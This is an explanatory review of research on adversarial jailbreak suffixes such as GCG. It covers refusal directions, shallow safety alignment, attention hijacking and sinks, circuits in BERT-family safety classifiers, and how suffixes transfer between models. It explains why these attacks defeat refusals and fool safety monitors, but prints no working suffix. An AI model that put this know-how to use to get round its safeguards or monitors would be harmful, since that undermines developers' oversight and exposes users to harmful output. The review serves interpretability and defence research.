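Chen and colleagues studied five open models and five attack methods, including GCG, with 100 successful attacks for each combination. They chose the slope $g$ at the original request as $U$, assuming that an unaltered request leads to refusal mainly because it is harmful. This makes $R$ zero at the original request by definition. $R$ was no longer zero when they added blank placeholders where the attack text would go. They then gradually changed the placeholders into the attack text and found that nearly all of the movement from refusing to answering was along $R$.

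For suffixes, both findings follow almost entirely from the choice of $U$. Because $U$ has no component at the added positions, any sensitivity to those positions belongs to $R$. A suffix changes only those positions, so its entire effect on the score must be along $R$. The experiments therefore can't show whether the model's judgement of harm survived.

They also found that many attacks, across all methods, succeeded within the first 5% of the gradual change, when the embeddings in the added positions did not yet correspond to any real tokens. This finding doesn't have the same problem, and it suggests that a small change to the input is enough to make some models comply, though it isn't clear how many of these attacks used suffixes.

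### Refusal is more than one direction

A suffix could lower the refusal signal along one direction and leave it intact along others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of directions that control refusal, called *cones*. Any mixture of a cone's few basic directions also controls refusal, as long as none of them has a negative weight. Every model tested had cones with up to five dimensions.

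In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, removing one direction from another leaves about 87% of the other's length. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

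For harmful requests, then, a single direction summarizes reasonably well whether a model will refuse, but it leaves out much of what goes into a refusal. The drop that Arditi and colleagues measured along this direction may be only part of their suffix's effect.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, optimised suffixes directly against the refusal signal in Llama-2-7B. They got fewer refusal phrases when they targeted the signal throughout the model than when they targeted it in one place. Refusal may be spread through the model, but they point out that a broader target may simply give the search more information. Stricter judges rated no more than 9% of the replies harmful, so the result is much more about the absence of refusal phrases than about real compliance.

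In experiments that copied activations from one prompt to another, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that the model constructs refusal most actively at the token immediately after the harmful content. If a request ends with its harmful phrase, that token is the first one in the suffix. The rest of the suffix comes later, so it can't change the model's vectors at that token and can only interfere with how later tokens use them.

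### Why the opening words decide so much

The refusal signal matters most at the last template token, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly affects this word and the few after it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

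Starting with a refusal makes even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't usually go on to help, so safety training only has to teach it the opening words.

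To see whether it does much more than that, they took harmful answers $y$ written by another model and compared the safety-trained model with its base version at each token $k$:

$$D_k = D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. $D_k$ is large when the two models predict token $k$ very differently. In both Llama and Gemma models, $D_k$ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would.

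The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. In the invented example near the start, a suffix undid that protection just by making "Sure" more likely.

Qi and colleagues think this pattern comes from the training examples. People who write model answers have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for its own replies, and once it reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

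They tested the idea by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover after starting a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut each answer off at a random point and added a refusal. They then tried three attacks on the model: forcing its reply to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, adding GCG suffixes to requests, and varying the settings that control how randomly it picks its words.

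| Attack | Harmful replies before the extra training | Harmful replies after it |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens forced | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens forced | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, the 330 requests above | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, requests from the original GCG study | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests above | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The extra training nearly eliminated the effect of forced openings but only halved the success of suffixes on the same requests. A bigger improvement on forced openings was to be expected, because the training examples closely resembled them. Half of the time, the safety training also used an ordinary refusal with no harmful opening. This may have made the model more likely to refuse from the first word, which would also make suffixes less effective. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in suffix success came from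 the model's ability to recover from a harmful opening.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but cites this 2024 work for the claim. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first words aren't the start of the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the findings about refusal directions hold for these models, and that false or manipulated reasoning can override their refusals.

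### What happens after a forced opening

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) investigated how a forced opening continues to influence a model. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had to begin its replies with "Sure, here is", it refused 3 of 100 harmful requests instead of all 100. When the replies had to begin with "Sure, here is a poem about", the model almost never refused, but none of the replies contained harmful instructions, so "Sure" alone was not enough to produce them.

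Kwon then stopped roughly the first nine generated tokens of the reply from attending to the forced opening. Blocking any attention might disturb the model, so as a control Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention from the same tokens to other parts of the prompt. Matching the amounts was important because attention sinks would otherwise have made the comparison unfair.

| Attention blocked | Refusals | Replies with harmful content |
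|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early reply to the forced opening | 24% | 18% |
| Early reply to other text, equal amount | 1% | 50% |
| Late reply to the forced opening | 4% | 53% |
| Whole reply to the forced opening | 29% | 3% |

The intervention and its control give fairly good causal evidence that attention from the early part of the reply to the opening helps keep the model from refusing. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave almost the same result, refusing 25% of the time against 1% in the control. But most replies still weren't refusals, so attention to the opening is only part of the explanation. The experiment also couldn't affect the first generated token, which the model computes at the last token of the opening.

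The mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to safety. Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training. Blocking early attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Any language model tends to continue what it has begun, including a compliant opening. Safety training mainly determines what the model does when the opening has less influence. The chat model then often refused, while the base model's text just got worse.

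Kwon also restored refusals by changing the activations directly. Kwon took the model's average early activations when it refused and subtracted the average when it continued a forced opening. Adding the resulting vector early in the reply restored refusals on 74% of new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Adding only a direction for harmfulness restored refusals on 42%, compared with 13% for its random control. This again suggests that refusing involves more than a single direction.

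### From forced openings to suffixes

Once a suffix has led the model to write "Sure, here is" followed by the request, those words should make it more likely to continue, just as a forced opening does. On the 330 requests, suffixes produced harmful replies 36.5% of the time and forced openings did so 42% to 57% of the time, so the compliant opening alone could explain the suffixes' whole success rate. The comparison is rough, because the forced openings came from real harmful answers and a suffix doesn't always produce the opening it targets.

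Kwon's findings about harm recognition apply only partly to suffixes. A classifier trained to detect harm gave an average score of 0.975 to the requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with, about the same as for those it refused. The classifier read the activations at the last token before the reply. A forced opening comes after that token, so it could not change the score. A suffix comes before that token and can change the activations there, as it did in Qwen 1.8B. Only the activations at the request itself are sure to be unaffected.

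A forced opening also skips the model's choice between refusing and complying, which a suffix has to influence. Kwon's experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a suffix changes that choice. A suffix also stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of its reply, so it may keep weakening refusal after the opening. Researchers could test this by letting a model write the first few words with the suffix present, then deleting the suffix and having the model continue from its own opening. If the model complied as often as it does with the suffix left in, the suffix would be affecting compliance only through those first words.

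## How a suffix captures the model's attention

The model chooses the first word of its response at the last token of the chat template. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the *feed-forward block* works on each position separately. A suffix can therefore lower the refusal signal at the last template token only through attention.

In *attention hijacking*, the suffix supplies most of what attention passes to the positions just before the reply. This could reduce how much information about the request's harm reaches those positions, add information that works against refusal, or both.

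### The arithmetic of attention

Attention weights come from scores, one for each token, that measure how well its key matches the current query. A function called *softmax* turns the scores $s_j$ into weights $a_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose a request has ten tokens and each scores 1, so each gets 10% of the attention. Now add one suffix token with a score of 4. Its exponential is about 54.6, while the ten request tokens have a combined total of about 27.2. The suffix token's weight is therefore

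$$\frac{54.6}{54.6 + 27.2} \approx 0.67$$

The request tokens are left with about 3.3% each, although their scores haven't changed.

Small changes in the score have a large effect on attention. The suffix token would get 42% of the attention at a score of 3 and 85% at a score of 5. It needs a higher score to get the same share when the request is longer. Against 100 request tokens that each score 1, a suffix token scoring 4 gets only 17% and would need a score of about 6.3 to reach two-thirds.

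A suffix can also gain attention through its length. Twenty suffix tokens that each score 1 would take two-thirds of the attention from the ten request tokens, even though no single token stands out. But the random suffixes in the experiment by Arditi and colleagues showed that extra text alone isn't enough. The suffix has to score highly in heads that matter for refusal, pass on something that opposes refusal, or both.

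Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. Suppose each request token's value would raise the refusal signal by 3 if it had all of the attention. Without a suffix, the head adds 3 to the signal. If the suffix token takes 67% of the attention and its own value is neutral, the head adds about 1. If the suffix token's value is −3 instead, the head subtracts about 1. The attention weights are identical in the last two cases, so they would look the same on an attention map.

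In real models, a token's attention weight and its contribution can differ considerably. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes this for the first token of a text, which usually receives a large share of the attention. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that token's value vectors pointed slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the other tokens' values had a similarity of about 0.2 with one another. Setting the first token's values to zero in layers 2 to 30 showed that they had been filtering out noise by counteracting small contributions from tokens with little attention, an effect that the first token's weight alone does not show.

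### From the suffix to the template's last tokens

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied how information flows from the suffix to later tokens. They worked mainly with GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B and also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They first used *attention knockout*, which blocks chosen links between positions while the model runs. In the example above, blocking the link to the suffix token amounts to changing that token's score from 4 to minus infinity. Its weight falls to zero, and the weight of each request token returns to 10%. The attack depended on the links from the suffix to the template's closing tokens. Patching experiments, which copy activations from one run of the model into another, also located the mechanism there. The researchers call it "shallow" because it lies so close to the start of the reply.

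The model's design guarantees much of the knockout result. If the template tokens can't attend to the suffix in any layer, no information from the suffix can reach the position where the model generates its first word. The model then has almost the same information as it would with the bare request, so it should begin with a refusal. The effect of opening words described in the previous section would make it likely to continue refusing. The knockout confirms that the suffix affects the first word through the template tokens, but it reveals little about what information they carry.

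The researchers' second measure is more informative. At each template token $i$, the output $y_i$ of an attention layer is a sum of contributions from the tokens before it and from the token itself:

$$y_i = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{j}$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $v^h_j$ is what token $j$ would add to the residual stream through head $h$ at full weight. Let $y_{S \to i}$ be the part of the sum that comes from the suffix. Apart from scaling, the suffix's *dominance* is the dot product of that part with the whole:

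$$D_S \propto \langle\, y_{S \to i},\; y_i \,\rangle$$

Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 0) and everything else contributes (1, 3), for a total of (5, 3). Their dot products with the total are 20 and 14, so the suffix accounts for 20/34 of the output, or 59%. Unlike a raw attention weight, this measure is low for a token that receives a lot of attention but has a tiny value vector.

By this measure, GCG suffixes "irregularly and aggressively" take over the template tokens. Suffixes with greater dominance also tended to work on more requests. In Gemma2-2B the correlation varied by layer and was 0.55 at layer 20 of 26. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.62. These correlations are substantial, but one of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation between suffixes. They also don't establish causation, because a suffix that overcomes refusal for some other reason might also happen to be dominant.

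To test causation, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest contributions to the template's closing tokens as the model ran. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, and the models remained nearly as useful for ordinary tasks. The relative drop matters more than the initial 60%, which depended on the mix of successful and failed attacks the researchers chose. This test is better evidence than the knockout because it left most of the suffix's links in place. It still doesn't distinguish crowding out from opposition, since weakening a large contribution reduces both.

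Hijacking can't be total, either, because a model that received no information from the request could begin with "Sure" but couldn't then answer the question. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that the model components most responsible for successful jailbreaks attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at the same time. The researchers take this as support for an older idea that jailbreaks work by putting a model's safety constraints in conflict with its other objectives.

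Attention readings also depend on where the optimised string sits. Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful attacks with the string before the request, Llama-2 attended mostly to the request in most layers, though some of the earlier layers attended more to the string. They measured attention from the compliant opening, not from the template tokens, so their findings don't contradict the dominance results. But the findings make it hard to identify a successful attack by a large attention weight, and the researchers recommend also measuring internal signals such as the refusal direction.

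### Why models have attention sinks

Some tokens, called *attention sinks*, receive a great deal of attention in almost any text. They usually have little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, stresses that a token is a sink only if the attention it receives is out of proportion to what it contributes. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives more attention than any other in 98% of the attention heads.

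The usual explanation for attention sinks is that attention weights must add up to one. A head that detects apostrophes must still attend to something when there are none, and it can avoid disturbing the model by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes sinks as places to "park unused attention". When software deleted the earliest tokens of a long conversation to save memory, models began to produce gibberish. Keeping just the first four of those tokens allowed the models to process more than four million.

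Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a version of this explanation for a simple task. Each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first, which has no content. At every other position it has to output zero. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a single-layer model with a low enough error must satisfy

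$$\Pr\big(a_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ at every non-trigger position } i\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $a_{i,1}$ is the attention from position $i$ to the first token. The reasoning goes roughly as follows. If the model attended to an ordinary token at a position where it should output zero, that token's value would have to be almost zero. But the model needs the same token's value to compute the average at the trigger, so the value can't be almost zero for ordinary tokens in general. The first token is the only safe place for the unused attention.

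For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink, at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also showed that a model can solve the task without a sink if its attention instead uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one.

The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo cites similar behaviour in real models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama-2-7B, spreads its attention widely over code but attends to the first token on ordinary prose. The code fragments in a suffix might conceivably activate heads like the second, so code could have an effect even if the model doesn't treat the request as part of a program.

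Sinks are common and arise from ordinary training, without any attack. Gu, Pang and colleagues found them across language models and kinds of input, even in small models.

The first token is the most frequent sink because every later position can attend to it. Su and colleagues also list full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning as sinks in chat models. BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once instead of generating one, behaves similarly. Many of its early heads attend to the marker at the start of the text, middle heads to the marker that separates passages, and late heads to full stops and commas. These tokens often get more than half of a head's attention. A separator or comma appears in nearly every text and carries little information about its subject, which makes it a convenient place for surplus attention.

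Template tokens can become sinks for the same reason. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for sinks in 11 families of models. In DeepSeek-14B, a model trained to reason before answering, the first three tokens were sinks, and two of them belonged to the chat template.

They also found sinks that formed much later. In DeepSeek-14B, certain tokens with little meaning behaved normally until layer 22, where the feed-forward block turned their vectors towards the first token's vector and made them much longer. The tokens then began to draw extra attention. This effect lasted between 2 and 22 layers, and tokens with longer vectors drew more attention for more layers. The tokens that would become sinks were already distinguishable from similar tokens by layer 19.

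Wong and colleagues studied long solutions to maths problems, not suffixes, and many of the model families had no late sinks. But their work shows that a feed-forward block can determine which tokens receive attention, so a large attention weight may result from something the model computed earlier at that token.

### Suffix tokens as sinks

According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, the tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and damping it lowered success by up to 84%. The pattern held for several models and several methods of finding suffixes.

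The 276% rise must be relative, since a success rate can't go up by 276 percentage points. It multiplies the rate by 3.76, so an attack that succeeded 20% of the time would go to about 75%, and only attacks that started below 27% could rise that much. If the 84% reduction is also relative, it would take an attack from 50% to 8%. Both figures are the largest effects the researchers found, and typical effects were presumably smaller. The two results support each other, because a general disruption of the model could explain why damping broke the attacks but not why amplification made them more successful.

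The researchers traced the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens add small changes along this direction that lower the refusal signal over many layers. In the earlier example, a request had a signal strength of 7 and the model refused above 4. If each of 20 layers lowered the strength by 0.2, it would fall to 3 and the model would comply.

Sinks could also explain the punctuation in suffixes, since a search that benefits from sinks would tend to keep it.

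A normal sink is useful because it receives attention without adding much. Wong and colleagues found that sink tokens have smaller value vectors than other tokens. A suffix that acted as a normal sink could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, as in the example with a neutral value, but it would add little along the refusal direction. The suffix sinks in the jailbreak study seem to draw attention as normal sinks do, but also to contribute something that normal sinks lack. However, even a small value vector can matter when it has most of the weight in many heads.

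### A signal that forms before attention moves it

The clearest evidence that attention is only part of the mechanism comes from classifiers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* covers GCG attacks on four safety classifiers from the BERT family. Using *activation patching*, the researchers ran a classifier on two versions of an input, copied a single activation from one run into the other, and checked how much the verdict changed. If copying an activation from a run without the attack into the attacked run restores the correct verdict, the attack depends on that activation.

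Testing every activation this way takes a separate run for each. The researchers therefore also used *attribution patching*, which estimates the change in the classifier's score $m$ from a slope:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{attack}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is the same kind of shortcut that GCG uses to choose tokens, and it can go wrong for the same reason. Actual patching doesn't have this weakness, so the two methods work well together.

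They found a two-stage circuit in all four classifiers. The adversarial signal first formed in the early feed-forward blocks, at the positions of the suffix tokens. Attention then passed it to the rest of the text, and this step depended on the suffix tokens' keys.

In the arithmetic above, a suffix token scores 4 because its key matches the query. The model computes that key from the token's current vector, which earlier feed-forward blocks have already changed. A researcher who measured only attention would see that the suffix had captured it, but would miss the feed-forward computation that made this possible.

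The feed-forward signal was also specific. A feed-forward block contains thousands of units called neurons, each responding to some pattern in the vector at its position. The researchers worked out what the neurons that recurred across GCG searches responded to, then used this to write readable examples that the classifiers misclassified. These examples also worked on NemoGuard safety monitors roughly ten times the size of the classifiers. If the suffixes had worked only by drawing attention, there would be no particular reason for readable text aimed at the same neurons to work too.

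Feed-forward blocks and attention heads divided the work in a similar way in a classifier with no adversarial suffix. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studied a model that had learned to judge the sentiment of a text partly from actors' names. The feed-forward blocks, especially the first, retrieved features associated with a name at the name's position. A few attention heads then carried those features to the position where the model produced its classification. The feed-forward blocks had little direct effect on the classification and influenced it through the heads' value vectors, whereas the researchers studying the safety classifiers emphasise the keys. Keys determine how much attention a token gets, and values determine what it passes on, so the two circuits may work somewhat differently.

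Disabling attention heads that carry an adversarial signal can still protect a classifier, even if the signal forms elsewhere. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), researchers attacked toxicity classifiers and used activation patching to find the most vulnerable attention heads. Setting the output of those heads to zero made the classifiers more accurate under attack and preserved their performance on ordinary text.

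We can't assume that chat models use the same two-stage circuit as BERT. In BERT, every token can attend to tokens before and after it, so a suffix can change the vectors of the text before it. In a chat model, a suffix can change only later positions. BERT classifiers are also much smaller, and they output a verdict rather than the first word of a reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the role of the feed-forward blocks, so chat models could have a similar first stage, but their results provide no evidence of one.

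### Cause or carrier

The three main studies intervened at different points:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Small chat models | Links and strong contributions from the suffix to the template's last tokens | Weakening them at least halved attack success |
| *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* | Several language models | The influence of sink tokens in the suffix | Success rose by up to 276% or fell by up to 84% |
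| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* | Four BERT-family classifiers | Individual activations, including feed-forward activations and attention keys | The signal formed in feed-forward blocks and then spread through attention |

They agree that the suffix's influence reaches the rest of the model through attention, and that interfering with this process changes the result. The first point follows from how these models work, but the more selective interventions did not have to change the result. A model might have had so many routes from the suffix to the reply that weakening the strongest contributions made no difference.

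Attention therefore carries the suffix's effect in every case, and in chat models how much it carries also seems to be a cause of the attack's success. Increasing or decreasing the influence of the suffix's strongest tokens correspondingly changed how often the model complied. It is much less certain that the effect begins in attention. It didn't in the classifiers, and late sinks show that feed-forward blocks in language models can also determine where attention goes.

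Research on individual heads doesn't settle this either. Yin and colleagues disabled refusal by directly changing the outputs of eight heads, which bypasses both the attention weights and the values.

To separate the effect of captured attention from that of the suffix's content, researchers could run a harmful request once with a working suffix and once with a random one of the same length. They would then rerun the model with the attention weights from the first run and the suffix's value vectors from the second, and then the reverse. The model should comply under the first combination if captured attention is enough, and under the second if the suffix's content matters most.

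Judging by the invented figures from the start of this section, the effect could come from both the suffix token's weight and its value. With a random suffix token that scores 1 and has a neutral value, the head adds about 2.7 to the refusal signal. Giving that token the working suffix's weight lowers this contribution to 1, while giving it the working suffix's value of −3 lowers it to about 2.5. Making both changes lowers it to −1. The combined drop is about twice the sum of the separate drops because the weight multiplies the value.

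An experiment could look for the first stage in chat models. It would replace the early feed-forward activations at the suffix positions with those from a random suffix, let the rest of the model run normally, and measure how much the template tokens attend to the suffix. If that attention fell and the refusal returned, the capture of attention would result from something the model had already computed from the suffix.

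## Why one suffix works on many requests and on other models

*Universality* means that one suffix works on many requests that weren't used to find it. *Transfer* means that a suffix found on one model works on another. Researchers often combine them in a single success rate, but the two need different explanations. Universality involves only one model, and a suffix that weakens that model's refusal signal in general should work on most requests. Transfer requires two models with different weights to react in the same way to the same odd string.

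### The 2023 transfer figures

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests to commercial models, so their results depend on the suffixes working on both new requests and new models. The success rates given near the start are for the best single suffix. The paper's highest figures count a request as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or a longer one made by joining them.

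| Model | Best single suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which matches neither model's result here, and another passage gives 87.9% and 53.6%. PaLM-2's 66% needs the most careful interpretation. Its replies varied from one try to the next, so the researchers sampled eight per suffix and counted a success if any of them was harmful. With four suffixes, that makes up to 32 tries per request. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 3.3% chance on each would be enough to reach 66%.

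Zou and colleagues suggested that the attacks worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*, and in image recognition, attacks transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones. The results for suffixes found on Vicuna alone fit this idea. These suffixes worked on about 34% of requests to each GPT model, 2.6% of those to Claude 1 and none of those to Claude 2. They also worked on 31.7% of requests to PaLM-2, an apparent exception, but each request got eight tries, so a success rate of under 5% per try could produce that figure.

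However, adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, so a connection to ChatGPT can't be the only reason suffixes transfer. Each of these rates also comes from only one or two suffixes. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a content filter, which could lower success rates regardless of how the model itself would respond.

The researchers proposed distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way to see whether suffixes would transfer to them better. They did optimise suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies, and these suffixes had the highest average success across a group of other models. But the conjecture predicts better transfer to Claude in particular, and an average across models can't show whether that happened.

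### Universal suffixes from a single request

Zou and colleagues optimised each suffix on many requests because they wanted it to be universal. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), Huang, Shah and colleagues found that optimising on one request can be enough. They optimised a separate suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

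Picking the best of 50 suffixes makes any method look better. If every suffix had a true success rate of 34% and the results differed only by luck, the best would still score about 49%. The actual best scored far higher, so some suffixes are much more universal than others. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for this variation. First, GCG's results are far from optimal and vary a lot between runs, even for the same request. Second, some requests tend to yield more universal suffixes than others, and this difference held up over ten runs.

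Some of these suffixes also worked on other models. An earlier abstract of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that suffixes picked from a set of 50 found on Llama-2 worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) use "universal" to mean transfer between models, so their title doesn't contradict this. They repeated each of the three kinds of search from 2023 three times and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. Some transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2.

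Meade and colleagues agree with Huang and colleagues that one suffix can work on many requests. Suffixes optimised on 25 requests worked even better on 25 new ones in four models whose safety training consisted only of imitating example replies. The suffixes also worked on requests from quite different areas, such as hate speech.

Much of the disagreement about transfer comes from how the researchers chose and counted suffixes. Huang and colleagues emphasise the best of 50 suffixes, while Meade and colleagues average over three. If three suffixes work on 60%, 3% and 0% of requests to a model, the best success rate is 60% but the average is 21%. Meade and colleagues claim that most GCG runs don't find a suffix that works on most other models, but they don't deny that transferable suffixes exist.

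Transfer also depends on the target model. Huang and colleagues got high transfer rates on Mistral and Vicuna, but they too found fairly low transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3.

Scoring helps explain why Meade and colleagues' results differ from the 2023 results. It doesn't explain their disagreement with Huang and colleagues, because both 2024 studies used versions of Llama Guard, a classifier that detects harmful replies. Meade and colleagues say that the 2023 study looked for standard refusal phrases, which can count a harmless or irrelevant reply as a success. When Meade and colleagues used that method, they reproduced several of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

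The models that best resisted transfer had all been through *preference training*, in which developers train a model using judgements about which replies are better. These models also resisted direct attacks, so it's hard to tell whether we can learn anything about transfer itself from their resistance. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised its own rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, so they had little effect that could transfer to another model.

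### What the successful suffixes have in common

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this variation on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 resulting suffixes on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 results per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

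They measured three properties using the refusal direction $\hat r$. Let $h_i$ be the model's activation after request $i$ alone, and $h_{ij}$ its activation after the same request with suffix $j$. Then

$$c_i = \hat r \cdot h_i \qquad p_{ij} = \hat r \cdot h_i - \hat r \cdot h_{ij} \qquad o_{ij} = \big\lVert (h_{ij} - h_i) + p_{ij}\,\hat r \big\rVert$$

The *refusal connectivity* $c_i$ is the strength of the refusal signal before the suffix is added. The *suffix push* $p_{ij}$ is how much the suffix lowers that signal. The *orthogonal shift* $o_{ij}$ is the size of the activation's change at right angles to the refusal direction. In the earlier two-number example, where a suffix moved the activation from (5, 5) to (5, 0), the refusal connectivity was 7, the push was 4 and the orthogonal shift was 3.

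Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to see how well these properties predicted success, first one at a time and then together. The coefficients below give the change in the log-odds of success when a property rises by one standard deviation. Those marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
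| Refusal connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor of success. In Qwen, a push one standard deviation above average raises the chance of success for a typical request and suffix from about 3% to 39%. In Llama-3.2, it raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%. Together, the three properties account for 69% of the variation in success in Qwen but only 19% in Llama-3.2, so much of what makes a suffix work on Llama-3.2 is not captured by these properties.

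The refusal signal left after adding the suffix equals the connectivity (the request's signal without the suffix) minus the push (how much the suffix lowers it). This explains why connectivity matters in Qwen and Llama-2 only when the regression also includes push. A push of 4 leaves a signal of 3 if the request started at 7, but only 1 if it started at 5. The regression therefore mostly predicts refusal from the signal just before the reply, so a strong relationship is expected. The result is still valuable because Arditi and colleagues had observed the drop in this signal for only one suffix on one model, while Ball and colleagues found that the drop distinguishes successful from unsuccessful suffixes in four models.

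A simple explanation for why one suffix works on many requests is that harmful requests produce much the same refusal signal in a model. A suffix that lowers this signal enough on one request will often do so on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that more universal suffixes also dominate attention more, and this may be how they lower the signal.

If a suffix worked through something specific to the request it was made for, it should work mainly on similar requests. Ball and colleagues measured similarity with the model's own activations and with a separate model that compares sentences. A suffix that worked on one request was slightly more likely to work on similar ones, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. All 100 requests were harmful questions from one collection, so similarity might matter more across a wider range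 of text.

In one of two interventions, they also had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways. Versions with a stronger refusal signal were only slightly harder to attack, with correlations of −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama-3.2. Some of the rewordings also made the request hypothetical, which could affect the reply in other ways.

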